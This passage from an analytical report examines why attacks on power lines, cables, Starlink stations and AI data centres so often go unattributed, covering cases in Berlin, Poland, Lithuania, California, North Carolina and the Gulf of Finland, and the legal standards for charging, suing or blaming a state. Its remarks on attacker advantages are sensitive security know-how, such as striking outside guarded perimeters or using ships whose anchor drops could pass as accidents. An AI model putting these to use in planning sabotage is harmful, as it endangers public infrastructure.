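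Someone who truthfully claims an attack may still lie about why they did it. Motives are harder to check than details of the attack, which police can withhold from the press to see who gets them right. Yet researchers often have little evidence besides the claim itself. Lubrano attributes a November 2025 arson attack on the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, France, to an anarchist cell, citing only the communiqué that claimed responsibility as evidence.

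### The Volcano Group

Early on 3 January 2026, a fire on a cable bridge near the Lichterfelde power station in Berlin cut off electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, some for up to five days in freezing weather. The Volcano Group (Vulkangruppe) claimed responsibility in a long letter. It named the fossil fuel economy as its target and cited the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technologies, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026).

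Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz* reports that the authors wrote that power cuts had not been the aim, but they also claimed to have deliberately chosen the city's wealthier districts. These differing accounts make it hard to say how much AI had to do with the attack. The cables that burned supplied homes and shops, and the authors could have added AI because it was in the news.

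By the day after the fire, officials were treating it as the work of left-wing extremists. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, called the letter authentic, which could mean that the attackers wrote it or that they belong to the group that has used the name before. The first is much easier to establish, because a letter can contain details of the fire, while the second requires some idea of who the group is.

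Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stromausfall in Berlin* (2026) reported six days after the fire that the authorities couldn't connect any specific person with the Volcano Group. People have signed letters with a series of names taken from Icelandic volcanoes since 2011, and Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure in that time, including one that stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024. "Volcano Group" is therefore a label for a series of similar attacks and letters, much like the labels that security firms give to hackers, except that anyone can adopt it by signing a letter.

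Two more letters followed. In one, dated 8 January, its writers regretted the effect on ordinary Berliners and said they would have chosen a warmer time of year had they known the consequences. The other came from people who described themselves as the original members from 2011. They disowned the attack, saying they had fought military deployments, not basic services. Computer Weekly notes that nobody can verify who wrote any of these letters. The disavowal may be genuine, which would mean that other people now use the group's name, or it may come from someone with no connection to the group.

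*Angriff auf Berliner Stromnetz* reports that people online speculated that a Russian intelligence service was responsible. The letter can't settle this, because a close resemblance to the earlier letters is about as likely under either theory: a foreign service that wanted Germans to blame the far left would have imitated them. The main argument for the officials' view is the history of similar attacks in and around Berlin, which makes another by the same circle the simplest explanation. The Russian theory would need its own evidence, such as a payment or a contact abroad, and investigators have announced none. Federal prosecutors opened the case on suspicion of membership in a terrorist organisation, sabotage and arson.

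The letter also claimed that the cables were "not publicly documented". If so, police could look for people with access to unpublished plans. But Berlin's energy senator thought the attackers had probably used public information, in which case almost anyone could be a suspect.

Police collected several hundred hours of video in the first days. Federal prosecutors later offered a reward of one million euros, and several hundred tips had arrived by the time the offer ended on 24 February. When Koch-Klaucke (2026), in *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, asked the Federal Criminal Police Office about its progress in July, it declined to give details, and he concluded that the police had no promising lead. Four days later Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, relayed a Welt am Sonntag report that the office had identified suspects. The office's earlier silence was hardly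 evidence either way, because police have as much reason to keep quiet when they are close to an arrest as when they are stuck. As far as the public record shows, nobody has been charged with the attack.

A case can also remain unresolved after police identify suspects. After the fire at Adlershof, a technology park in south-east Berlin, in September 2025, police identified four suspects. In March 2026 they searched 17 flats and other rooms in four towns and cities, and took phones and equipment for detecting cameras, microphones and bugs. The suspects went to court to stop police from analysing the seized items. A year after the fire, no court had ruled on this, according to *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026). If the suspects win, police will have to return the phones and may be unable to use them as evidence.

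### From Sofia to Vilnius

On the night of 17 to 18 October 2026, two people started a fire in the grounds of a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania. SpaceX rents premises there for Starlink, its satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army relies on. A guard quickly put the fire out. Cameras filmed the suspects, but the interior minister said the next day that it wasn't clear who they were and that investigators had not tied the attack to any country, tv3.lt reports.

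The names of the two people in the footage came from an earlier fire at a satellite station near Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, on 9 October. 24 Chasa's *Правим общ прокурорски екип за палежа на Starlink с още 3 държави* reports that two 19-year-olds from Germany drove into Bulgaria from Serbia shortly before six that morning. The fire started at about 22:55, and an hour and a half later they had left through the same border crossing, without having stayed anywhere overnight. Fakti.bg's *Lithuania files terrorism charges over Starlink arson* reports that they had told border officials they were tourists.

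A one-day trip is suspicious but not rare. Suppose 200 travellers entered Bulgaria that day and left within a few hours of the fire. If each innocent traveller had a one in 10,000 chance of arriving in Lithuania just before the second fire, the number of innocent people expected on both lists would be:

200 × 0.0001 = 0.02

Anyone who was in both places is therefore very likely to be involved. ByteDance's search for faulty machines uses the same reasoning. The calculation assumes that innocent people had no reason to make both trips, so investigators would first have to rule out people such as engineers who maintain Starlink antennas.

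German police arrested the two men in Duisburg on 23 October (26 October according to 24 Chasa), on Bulgarian warrants. Lithuanian prosecutors named them as suspects on 27 October, in a case that includes an allegation of carrying out a terrorist attack. Two days later, Lithuanian police said the men were also linked to the people who set fire to a Starlink station in Poland in September, according to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries*.

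Bulgarian officials had identified the two men for the first fire before the men went to Lithuania, but this did not prevent the second fire. According to 24 Chasa, the European arrest warrants were still going through the courts when the men went there.

It is less certain who sponsored the fire. Lithuania's prime minister described it as part of Russia's hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The police said they were examining possible links to Russia and had not established the ultimate motive. Mediafax's *Doi bărbați, arestați în Germania pentru tentativa de incendiere a echipamentelor Starlink* reports that, according to a senior police official, the suspects had no ties to Lithuania, knew exactly where to go and had prepared in advance. This is good evidence that the fire was planned, and it suggests that somebody may have instructed the suspects, but it is much weaker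 evidence of who that was.

### From the arsonists to the people who hired them

The Polish fire is a better test of how far a chain of hired attackers can be traced, because police have arrested people at more than one link. On the night of 22 to 23 September 2026, two masked men set fire to the power supply of a Starlink ground station in Wola Krobowska, about 50 kilometres south of Warsaw, but the station kept working.

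Several clues led to the two suspects, both Turkish citizens living in Germany. Adevărul's *Gruparea mafiotă turcă suspectată că incendiază stații Starlink în Europa pentru Rusia* reports that security officers had stopped two men near the site that night but let them go when they showed false papers. A taxi driver had also accidentally recorded the suspects' conversation, according to UA.News' *Four countries discuss Starlink arson investigation*. German police arrested the suspects on 12 October at Poland's request.

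Police had more trouble identifying the driver. They held a man in Berlin on suspicion of driving the two to Poland, but released him because they couldn't prove he was involved, according to Fakti.bg's *Starlink arson in Poland*. German prosecutors later said a woman had driven them.

On 3 November police arrested another Turkish citizen near Stuttgart. They accuse him of hiring the two men from Germany and arranging the drive. *Starlink-Anschlag* (2026) reports that police seized eight mobile phones and some ammunition. The phones may be the most important evidence in the case, because if the man took orders from somebody, one of them may contain the messages. A careful sponsor, however, would appear only under a nickname.

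The Straits Times' *German court approves extradition of Starlink sabotage suspects to Poland* reports that a Stuttgart court approved the extradition of the two alleged arsonists on 30 November. They have since been handed over to Poland, according to RMF24's *Podpalenie stacji Starlink. Turcy zostali wydani Polsce*, and Poland is also seeking a man who allegedly organised their trip. He may be the man German police arrested in November.

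The evidence is weaker beyond the alleged organiser. The Insider's *Turkish crime group suspected in Starlink station arson in Poland* cites a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel that the two men either belonged to the Daltons, a Turkish criminal gang, or were hired by its members. German investigators find it hard to say who belongs to the gang, because its membership keeps changing and imitators use its name. In the taxi, the men also allegedly hinted at ties to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a Kurdish militant group, though they may have been boasting.

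The gang's link to Russia depends largely on its leader, Beratcan Gökdemir. German intelligence services say Russian authorities detained him in 2024, then released him and placed him under their protection. If that is right, Russian officials were well placed to ask him for a favour, but it doesn't show that they asked for this one.

A few invented numbers show how quickly such a chain loses strength. Suppose it is 95% likely that the two men set the fire. If they did, it is 90% likely that the arrested organiser hired them. If he did, it is 60% likely that he was working for the gang, and if so, 60% likely that the gang was working for a Russian service. The probability that the whole chain is right is:

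0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.31

Each link in the chain looks more likely than not, but the chance that all of them hold is only 31%. The chance that Russia was behind the fire is higher, because a Russian service could have hired the organiser directly, without the gang. The targets also suggest Russian involvement, whoever passed on the orders. Within four weeks, people travelled to three countries to burn equipment that helps Ukraine's army communicate, and a gang that lives on extortion and arms trafficking has no obvious reason of its own to do that.

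Poland's minister for the intelligence services, Tomasz Siemoniak, said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible. He may have seen intercepted messages that he can't publish. The German prosecutors only suspect Russian intelligence, and Moscow has rejected similar allegations over the fire in Vilnius as unfounded.

Sponsors have good reason to use several intermediaries when they want a fire set. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian intelligence and organised crime whom Adevărul quotes, says Moscow has relied more on hired criminals since European governments expelled many of its spies in 2022. Like Dana, each hired criminal needs to know only who pays them. A career criminal may also fear the gang more than prison.

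Police can instead try to work down from the top of the gang. On 28 October Turkish police detained 85 suspected members of the Daltons in raids across 30 provinces. Lautman writes in *Turkey Arrests 85 Suspected Mafia Members* that it isn't clear whether any of them had anything to do with Starlink. BNT's headline, *Турската полиция задържа 85 души за палежите на "Старлинк" в Полша*, presents these as arrests for the Polish fire, which seems wrong or at least premature. The article itself says the Turkish investigation into the gang first became public in August, a month before the fire.

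The raids may still produce evidence. According to Turkish police, the gang recruited people over social media and sent instructions by WhatsApp. If a phone seized in Turkey holds messages to one of the eight phones seized in Germany, investigators would have the link they now lack between the organiser and the gang. They would then need similar evidence linking the gang to Russia.

Prosecutors from Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria are setting up a joint team to exchange evidence like this. The team has to determine whether a single group carried out all three attacks and who gave the orders, according to UA.News' *Four European countries will join forces to investigate the Starlink arson attacks*.

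### Strikes in a war

When a drone or missile hits a data centre during a war, investigators rarely need DNA to work out which side sent it. This was largely true of the strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and of the drone strikes on sites belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. The responsible state may be obvious even when nobody outside its forces knows who launched the weapon.

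Whether the attacker meant to hit the data centre can still be disputed. A drone can miss its target, or air defences can bring it down on another building. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a hit on a data centre in Vladimir. How strongly a third strike suggests intent depends on how many raids there were, since more raids make accidental hits more likely.

Suppose each raid near a Yandex site has a 2% chance of hitting the site by accident. Over ten such raids, the expected number of accidental hits is 0.2, so three hits would be hard to explain by chance. Over 150 raids, the expected number is three, which is how many hits there were. Accidental hits are also more likely at a data centre next to a power station or an arms factory, because a drone meant for its neighbour could hit it instead.

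The pattern of damage is better evidence of intent than a statement from the attacking side. Several hits on one building, with nothing around it damaged, suggest that the building was the target. A government may call a deliberate strike on a civilian site an accident to avoid blame, or claim that it meant to hit a data centre that it hit by mistake.

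## Why do so many attacks on critical infrastructure stay unsolved?

A peacetime attack on critical infrastructure (the power, transport and communications networks that a country relies on) often has no known perpetrator years later, whereas in a war it is usually clear which side sent a drone. How often peacetime attacks stay unsolved is hard to say, because the databases that count them use different definitions of attribution.

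### What the databases count

The Global Terrorism Database, compiled at the University of Maryland, covers attacks by non-state groups and individuals. The edition covering 1970 to 2017 contains about 182,000 attacks and lists the perpetrator as unknown in about 46% of them. Many of these were bombings in countries at war, such as Iraq, so the figure is a poor guide to attacks on substations in Europe or the United States.

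The figure is also lower than the share that police would call unsolved, because the compilers work from public reports and enter a group's name if those reports blame it, even if only on suspicion. By that standard, the Lichterfelde fire in Berlin would count as the work of the Volcano Group, although prosecutors aren't known to have charged anyone.

Solving a case can even remove it from the database. According to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023), the database includes politically motivated sabotage, such as arson attacks on phone masts by conspiracy theorists, but excludes state terrorism and crimes committed for profit. An attack therefore no longer qualifies if police prove that a state's officers set the fire or that thieves cut the cable for its copper.

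The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project that covers attacks over networks. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. In this dataset, an attribution is a public statement about who was responsible. Governments and security companies can both make one, and no court has to agree with it. Within the European Union, EuRepoC records the most attributions from Slovakia because a large security company is based there.

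Some of these statements come 50 months or more after the incident, so the share of unattributed incidents depends on when somebody calculates it. Suppose 30% of incidents are attributed within a year and another 30% over the following nine years. A researcher would find 70% of the incidents unattributed after one year, but only 40% after ten.

Counts of Russian sabotage in Europe leave out unattributed attacks, because an attack has to be blamed on Russia to be counted. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 in 2023. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) found disruptive elements in over 69% of the cyber operations attributed to Russian actors. If investigators find it easier to attribute disruptive attacks than quiet spying, the true share among all Russian operations is lower.

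Suppose that, of 100 substation fires, press reports blame a group for 50, courts convict somebody for 10, and officials blame Russia for 15. The unattributed share is 50% if attribution means blame in press reports, 90% if it means a conviction, and zero for a researcher who counts only the 15 fires blamed on Russia. Comparing such figures across databases is meaningless unless the definitions match.

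All these counts also leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* notes that intelligence agencies and military commands keep most of the measurable data on cyber conflict secret. Failed attacks can be missing too. According to EuRepoC, a severe attack on the Polish energy grid in 2025 did not affect the statistics because defenders stopped it in time.

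Attacks on infrastructure may not go unsolved more often than other property crimes. US police cleared about 17% of reported property crimes in 2019, mostly by arresting somebody. An unsolved attack on a substation is more alarming than an unsolved burglary, but police may have failed to solve both because nobody saw who did it.

### The shooting at Metcalf

At about one in the morning on 16 April 2013, somebody cut fibre-optic cables in underground vaults near the Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California, knocking out some local phone service. Half an hour later, one or more people with rifles began shooting at the substation from outside its fence. They fired for about 19 minutes and damaged 17 transformers, which leaked their cooling oil and overheated. Police arrived a minute or so after the shooting ended, found the gate locked and nothing visibly wrong, and left.

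Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the substation, rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but the repairs cost more than $15 million. Investigators found over 100 cartridge cases without fingerprints, and small piles of stones that might have marked firing positions. A security camera recorded flashes and sparks but not the attackers. The company offered a reward of $250,000.

In October 2015 an official at the Department of Homeland Security told an energy conference that there was some indication the shooter was an insider, but she didn't publish the evidence. The attackers knew which cables to cut and which part of a transformer to hit, which fits an insider. But anyone can look up how a transformer is cooled, and a patient outsider could find the vaults. If an insider would have shown that much knowledge 90% of the time and a well-prepared outsider 30% of the time, it favors an insider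 by a likelihood ratio of only 3.

Even proof that an insider attacked the Metcalf substation would not have identified the person. PG&E, which owned the substation, had about 20,000 employees, and contractors and former employees might have known as much as they did. Linwei Ding had to log in to Google's systems to copy its files, which left a record tied to his account. An insider at Metcalf could have used their knowledge of the site without using their access, and would then have left the same traces as an outsider. More than thirteen years after the attack, no arrest is publicly known.

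### Moore County

On the evening of 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died during the blackout, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Whoever fired the shots could therefore face a far more serious charge than property damage.

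The county, the state and Duke Energy, which owns the substations, together offered $75,000 for information. According to press reports, investigators recovered about two dozen cartridge cases. No one is publicly known to have been convicted.

Many people suspected that the attackers wanted to stop a drag show in the nearby town of Southern Pines. The show had drawn protests and was under way when the lights went out. The sheriff said he had no evidence of a connection. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because most counties have some disputed event on most weekends. An attack on almost any Saturday would have coincided with an event that could suggest a motive.

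Three weeks later, on Christmas Day, two men attacked four substations near Tacoma, Washington, cutting the power so that they could burgle a business. The FBI arrested them within a week, and both later pleaded guilty. Their crime was hardly more sophisticated than the earlier attack, but investigators had four sites to compare, and the men had carried phones whose records placed them near the substations.

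A reward can make up for missing evidence only if somebody other than the attacker knows what happened, which is likely if several people took part or an attacker boasted about it. If the attacker acted alone and told nobody, there is nobody to turn them in, whether the reward is $75,000 or the million euros that German prosecutors offered after the Berlin fire. Police and companies keep offering rewards because they pay only if the reward works. WSOC-TV's *Reward offered for help finding person accused of cutting fiber optic line* (2026) reports a $25,000 reward in August, after what the cable company Spectrum called a criminal attack on one of the lines.

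### The tanker that said its anchors were secure

Investigators in Finland, by contrast, quickly knew which ship had damaged undersea cables and who was on board, but struggled to turn that into a conviction. On 25 December 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S, which had left the Russian port of Ust-Luga, dragged its anchor along the floor of the Gulf of Finland for about 90 kilometres, damaging a power cable and four telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia.

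After the first cable failed, Finnish authorities contacted the ship. The crew gave false information about the anchors and sailed on, and the ship then damaged the other four cables, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). The Finns eventually told the crew to enter Finnish waters, where police and coast guards boarded the ship.

Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers with aggravated criminal mischief and aggravated interference with communications. They asked how anyone could fail to notice a dragging anchor for several hours. The officers blamed the drop in speed on engine trouble and bad weather. The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025) reports that prosecutors accused them of intentionally neglecting their duties. That is a narrower charge than setting out to cut the cables, which the court noted that nobody had alleged, according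 to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025). (The summary of the case in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, does describe the charge as intentional damage.)

Some evidence that might have settled the question of intent was missing. The ship's voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, wasn't working. The court also heard allegations that the ship's manager had told the captain to destroy communications and withhold information from the investigation. Nobody discussed Russia's possible responsibility at the trial.

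In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case. It found that the device holding the anchor had failed, and that what followed was an "incident of navigation". The cables lay in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond its territorial waters where Finland controls the resources but foreign ships may sail freely. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the country whose flag the ship flies or the accused person's own country can prosecute over a collision or other incident of navigation there. In this case that meant the Cook Islands, Georgia or India.

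The rule exists to protect sailors. In 1927 an international court allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas, and after the shipping world objected, later treaties reversed the result. But the rule can also protect people who damage cables. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, said the Finnish ruling on the Eagle S meant a ship could go on breaking cables without consequences as long as its flag state didn't care. The week after that ruling, *Finnish Prosecutors Appeal Court Ruling on Eagle S Cable Damage Case* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) noted that the Cook Islands registry had taken no public action against the ship.

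The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the dismissal on 27 August 2026. It reasoned that the alleged crime also took place in Finland because its effects were felt there. It accepted that an anchor can fall by accident, but held that this was no longer an accident comparable to a collision once the crew had allegedly given false answers and dragged the anchor for more than three hours. If the crew had stopped and checked the anchors when the authorities first called, at least the last four cables would have survived.

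That reading is sensible, but others are possible. In 1956 the drafters of an earlier convention gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident the rule covers, but the Court of Appeal said this didn't change its view. Finland's Supreme Court may decide the question, because the officers and the shipping company have asked it to hear an appeal. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) and LB.ua's *Операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026) both describe that request as pending in late October.

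The prosecution can therefore resume, but no court has decided whether the officers are guilty. All three have left Finland, so they may be absent if the trial restarts. The cable companies want about €105 million from them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*, a sum that three ships' officers probably could not pay. LB.ua puts the extra police costs at about €1.4 million (the 14 million in its headline is an error), mostly for overtime because the operation fell at Christmas.

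### The Fitburg

A year later, on 31 December 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres across the same gulf on its way from St Petersburg to Israel. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaged two of the cables. MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026) reports that Finnish police ended their investigation with four suspects. Prosecutors took two of them to trial.

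On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court, which had dismissed the Eagle S case, convicted the Russian captain and the Azerbaijani bosun of deliberately damaging the cables. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. Blueconomy's *Finlandia, prima condanna per sabotaggio di cavi sottomarini* calls it Finland's first conviction of this kind. The verdict isn't final. According to Lehto and Luoma's *Finland court convicts Russian captain, Azerbaijani crew member*, the captain will appeal and the bosun hadn't decided whether to.

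The two ships left similar scars on the seabed, but the Fitburg case led to prison and the other was dismissed. Part of the explanation is that the Court of Appeal ruled on jurisdiction less than three months before the Fitburg verdict, and that the two Fitburg defendants were still in Finland under travel bans. The evidence of intent was also better. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the court found the Fitburg's anchor was up when the ship left port, the device holding it worked, and the anchor came down again before the ship left Russian waters.

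The state of the device is stronger evidence than the crew's answer, as rough numbers illustrate. Suppose a crew that dropped its anchor on purpose would tell the coast guard that all was well 95% of the time, while a careless crew might say the same 50% of the time, because it hadn't checked or was afraid of the bill. The false answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Suppose also that investigators would find the device working 95% of the time if the crew lowered the anchor deliberately, and 5% of the time if it fell by accident. A working device then has a likelihood ratio of 19. On the Eagle S, the District Court found that the device had failed, so the best available evidence pointed towards an accident.

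The Fitburg verdict covers only two people. The fact that the anchor was lowered in Russian waters doesn't show whether a Russian agency gave the order. The ship had started from St Petersburg, so this would be equally likely if somebody else had paid the captain.

### Why these cases are hard

The Metcalf and Moore County attacks were hard to solve mainly because the attackers never had to meet anyone. They could shoot in the dark from outside the fence and drive away. Long cables are even more exposed. The Asheville Daily Planet's *Spartanburg trio linked to AT&T utility wire cuts in Dana* describes thieves who cut telephone wires for months around Dana, a rural North Carolina community where the lines run through thick woods. Investigators found that one suspect had sold the copper to a nearby recycling centre for $1,060.50.

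A thief who cuts a line for its copper has to sell the copper to profit from it, and the buyer may keep a record. A saboteur gets what they want as soon as the line fails, so there is no sale to trace. This is probably a large part of why sabotage is harder to solve than theft, even when both are done with the same tools.

Shooting a transformer or burning a cable takes no rare equipment or skills, so the list of suspects is very long. Suppose 50,000 people within a few hours' drive of a substation own a suitable rifle, and each is equally likely to have attacked it. Investigators then find evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if one particular person is guilty than if that person is innocent, which would be excellent evidence in most cases. The odds of guilt rise from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 50, so the person is still about 98% likely to be innocent. An attack that needed rare equipment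 or skills would leave investigators with far fewer suspects to start with.

Sabotage at sea is hard to prove mainly because most damage there is accidental. The cable industry counts 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide and attributes most of them to fishing gear and anchors. The Baltic had at least 12 breaks or faults between late 2023 and January 2025, according to Perfil's *Tensión en el Báltico, el nuevo frente de la guerra híbrida rusa*, and European authorities suspect that several were deliberate. A prosecutor has to prove which ones, and a saboteur can make that harder by using a badly maintained ship, whose anchor could plausibly have dropped by accident.

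When attackers are hired, as they may have been for the Starlink fires, investigators can identify them without finding out who hired them, which leaves the case only partly solved. The evidence linking attackers to a sponsor is often abroad. The Eagle S came from a Russian port, flew a Cook Islands flag and had officers from Georgia and India. A Finnish court can order a Finnish phone company to hand over records, but it depends on foreign governments for most evidence of what happened before the ship reached the gulf, and Russia has little reason to help.

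Infrastructure owners can also unintentionally make an investigation harder. Private companies own most of the cables in the Baltic, and they have customers waiting for service. Repair crews walk over the ground, replace the damaged parts and may throw the old ones away. Some owners don't tell the police about an attack, and OpenAI didn't report its 2023 breach to them. It is hard to know how many cases fail for these reasons, because nobody can list evidence that was thrown away before anyone looked at it. The documented cases support the other explanations much better. Police had access to the scenes at Metcalf and in Moore County but still couldn't solve the attacks.

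Finally, some attacks that seem unsolved to the public may have been solved in secret. The official who spoke about Metcalf evidently had information that she didn't share. A government that learned a culprit's name from an intercepted call may leave the case open rather than reveal that it can listen to such calls. But a government that has no idea who cut a cable will keep quiet too, so outsiders can't infer from silence that a case has been solved.

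### What carries over to AI data centres

An AI data centre is much better protected than the average substation. It has guards, cameras and badge readers, so a stranger who reaches the machines is likely to leave a record. But its power lines can run for many kilometres through open country, and its fibre-optic cables run through ducts that anyone with the right tool can open, as somebody did near the Metcalf substation.

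| Obstacle | Inside the fence | On the lines and cables outside |
|---|---|---|
| Few witnesses | Rarely | Usually |
| Cheap methods open to many people | Only for insiders | Yes |
| A plausible accident | Yes: faulty chips and software | Yes: diggers, storms, anchors |
| Hired proxies | Yes, including bribed staff | Yes |
| Evidence abroad | Mainly for network intrusions | If the attacker or sponsor is foreign |
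| Repairs before evidence is saved | Yes: software restarts jobs automatically | Yes: customers are waiting |
| Governments that keep quiet | If a state is suspected | If a state is suspected |

Guards at a data center help against people who enter it, which gives attackers a reason to strike from outside. Someone could stop a training run without touching a GPU by setting a fire under a cable bridge. Backup generators and a second power line make such an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't help identify the attacker.

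A cut sea cable threatens training less than a cut power line does, because the chips in a single data centre can keep exchanging results even if users on another continent can't reach the model. The Baltic cases matter more for companies that serve customers across a sea or that spread a training run over several sites.

An attack on the power line outside a data centre would cause a drop in voltage, which the data centre's power equipment would time to within a fraction of a second. Investigators could then search camera footage and phone records for the right few minutes. But they would need footage from where the attacker stood, which might be a field 20 kilometres away. The line there would usually belong to a power company, so the AI company would have to wait for the power company and the police to find out who had been there.

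## How much proof is needed to charge, accuse or retaliate?

Once police or an intelligence service have a suspect, the proof needed depends on the intended response. Prosecutors who want to jail a person need more proof than a company that wants its money back. A government that wants to retaliate against another state has to show something different from either.

The standards differ because the possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that acting against an innocent party does harm F, and letting a guilty one off does harm M. If p is the probability of guilt, acting carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding back carries p × M. Acting is the smaller risk when:

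p > F / (F + M)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes F ten times M, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The formula roughly explains why criminal courts demand more proof than civil ones, though judges don't calculate like this.

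### The four standards

| Standard | Who applies it | What they have to find | How sure they have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal court | That this person committed every element of the crime | Courts avoid giving a number, but commentators often suggest 90% or more |
| Balance of probabilities | A civil court | That the claimant's case is more likely true than not | Over 50% |
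| Intelligence assessment | Analysts advising a government | The most likely explanation | No minimum |
| State responsibility | An international court, or a government that wants to respond | That the act was a state's and broke that state's obligations | Unsettled |

Intelligence analysts report how likely something is and, separately, how good their evidence is. In US agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. "High confidence" means the judgement is based on good information from several sources, but the judgement can still be wrong. An analyst can therefore call something likely but have low confidence in that judgement, for example if the only evidence comes from one informant who may be lying.

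The rules on state responsibility come from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4 of the commission's Articles on State Responsibility, anything a state organ such as an army or ministry does counts as the state's own act. Under Article 8, the conduct of people the state doesn't employ counts only if they were acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state.

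The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but rejected Nicaragua's claim that everything the contras did was an American act. The contras' violations would have counted as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they were committed, and the contras' general dependence on the United States was not enough to show that.

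The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test in Duško Tadić's case, asking whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of an armed group. This meant helping to plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the two rulings because the tribunal was judging an individual and deciding which laws of war applied to him, not whether a state was responsible.

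Article 8 specifies what link to the state an accuser has to show, but not how strong the evidence must be. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), which examines an intrusion into South Korea's military cyber command, says the amount of evidence needed is unsettled. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence when a state faces the gravest charges, such as genocide.

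### An engineer, a company and a ministry

Suppose Tomas, an engineer at an AI laboratory, uses his own account to copy the laboratory's model weights. Police find a file with the same hash as the weights on a drive in his flat. Messages on his phone show the chief engineer of Northlake, a foreign company, offering him $400,000 and a job in exchange for the weights, and his bank records show that the money arrived. Northlake's government owns 40% of the company, and the government's defence ministry is a customer. Three weeks after the theft, an intelligence service records a call in which a ministry official thanks Northlake's director for "the new model".

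A criminal court would probably convict Tomas of theft. The log, the hash, the messages and the payment support each other, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for them. A charge of economic espionage would be harder to prove, as it was against Linwei Ding, because nothing shows that Tomas knew a foreign government would benefit. He could have looked up who owned Northlake, but that doesn't prove he did.

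The recorded call wouldn't fill that gap, because Tomas wasn't on it. The recording is also secret, and US law lets a judge approve a summary of secret evidence in place of the original only if the defendant can still make his case. Otherwise the government may have to choose between revealing how it recorded the call and dropping the charge.

The laboratory could also sue Northlake. It would have to show that the company probably knew the weights were stolen, and its chief engineer's messages are strong evidence of that. Northlake might reply that he acted without permission. If the court thought there was a 25% chance that he had, the laboratory would still win, whereas a criminal court with the same doubt should acquit the company. The laboratory could find it hard to collect the money if Northlake has no assets outside its own country.

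Suppose intelligence analysts put the probability that the ministry ordered the theft at 40% before they hear the call. The official's thanks would be 60% likely if the ministry had ordered the theft, and 20% likely if Northlake had stolen the weights on its own initiative and sold its customer a better product. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the probability to 67%. The analysts could report that the ministry likely ordered the theft, but with low confidence, because their case depends heavily on one ambiguous remark.

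The case for holding the state responsible fails. Part-ownership and a supply contract show a close relationship, but Article 8 requires that the state instructed, directed or controlled this theft. A recording of the official telling Northlake to get the weights would change that, because instructions are enough without proof of wider control. If the chief engineer were an undercover intelligence officer acting in his official role, Article 4 would apply instead. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting an act as its own, but a private thank-you is far from enough.

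Even a record of the ministry ordering the theft might not show that it broke an obligation to the victim's country, because international law has no general ban on spying. A breach is easier to argue in cases of sabotage. According to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise*, an operation against another state's computer infrastructure may violate that state's sovereignty, and the argument is stronger if the operation destroys equipment.

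The difference matters because Article 22 allows a state to respond to another's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, but only against the state responsible. A government that shuts down the wrong country's servers cannot rely on Article 22, even if it made an honest mistake.

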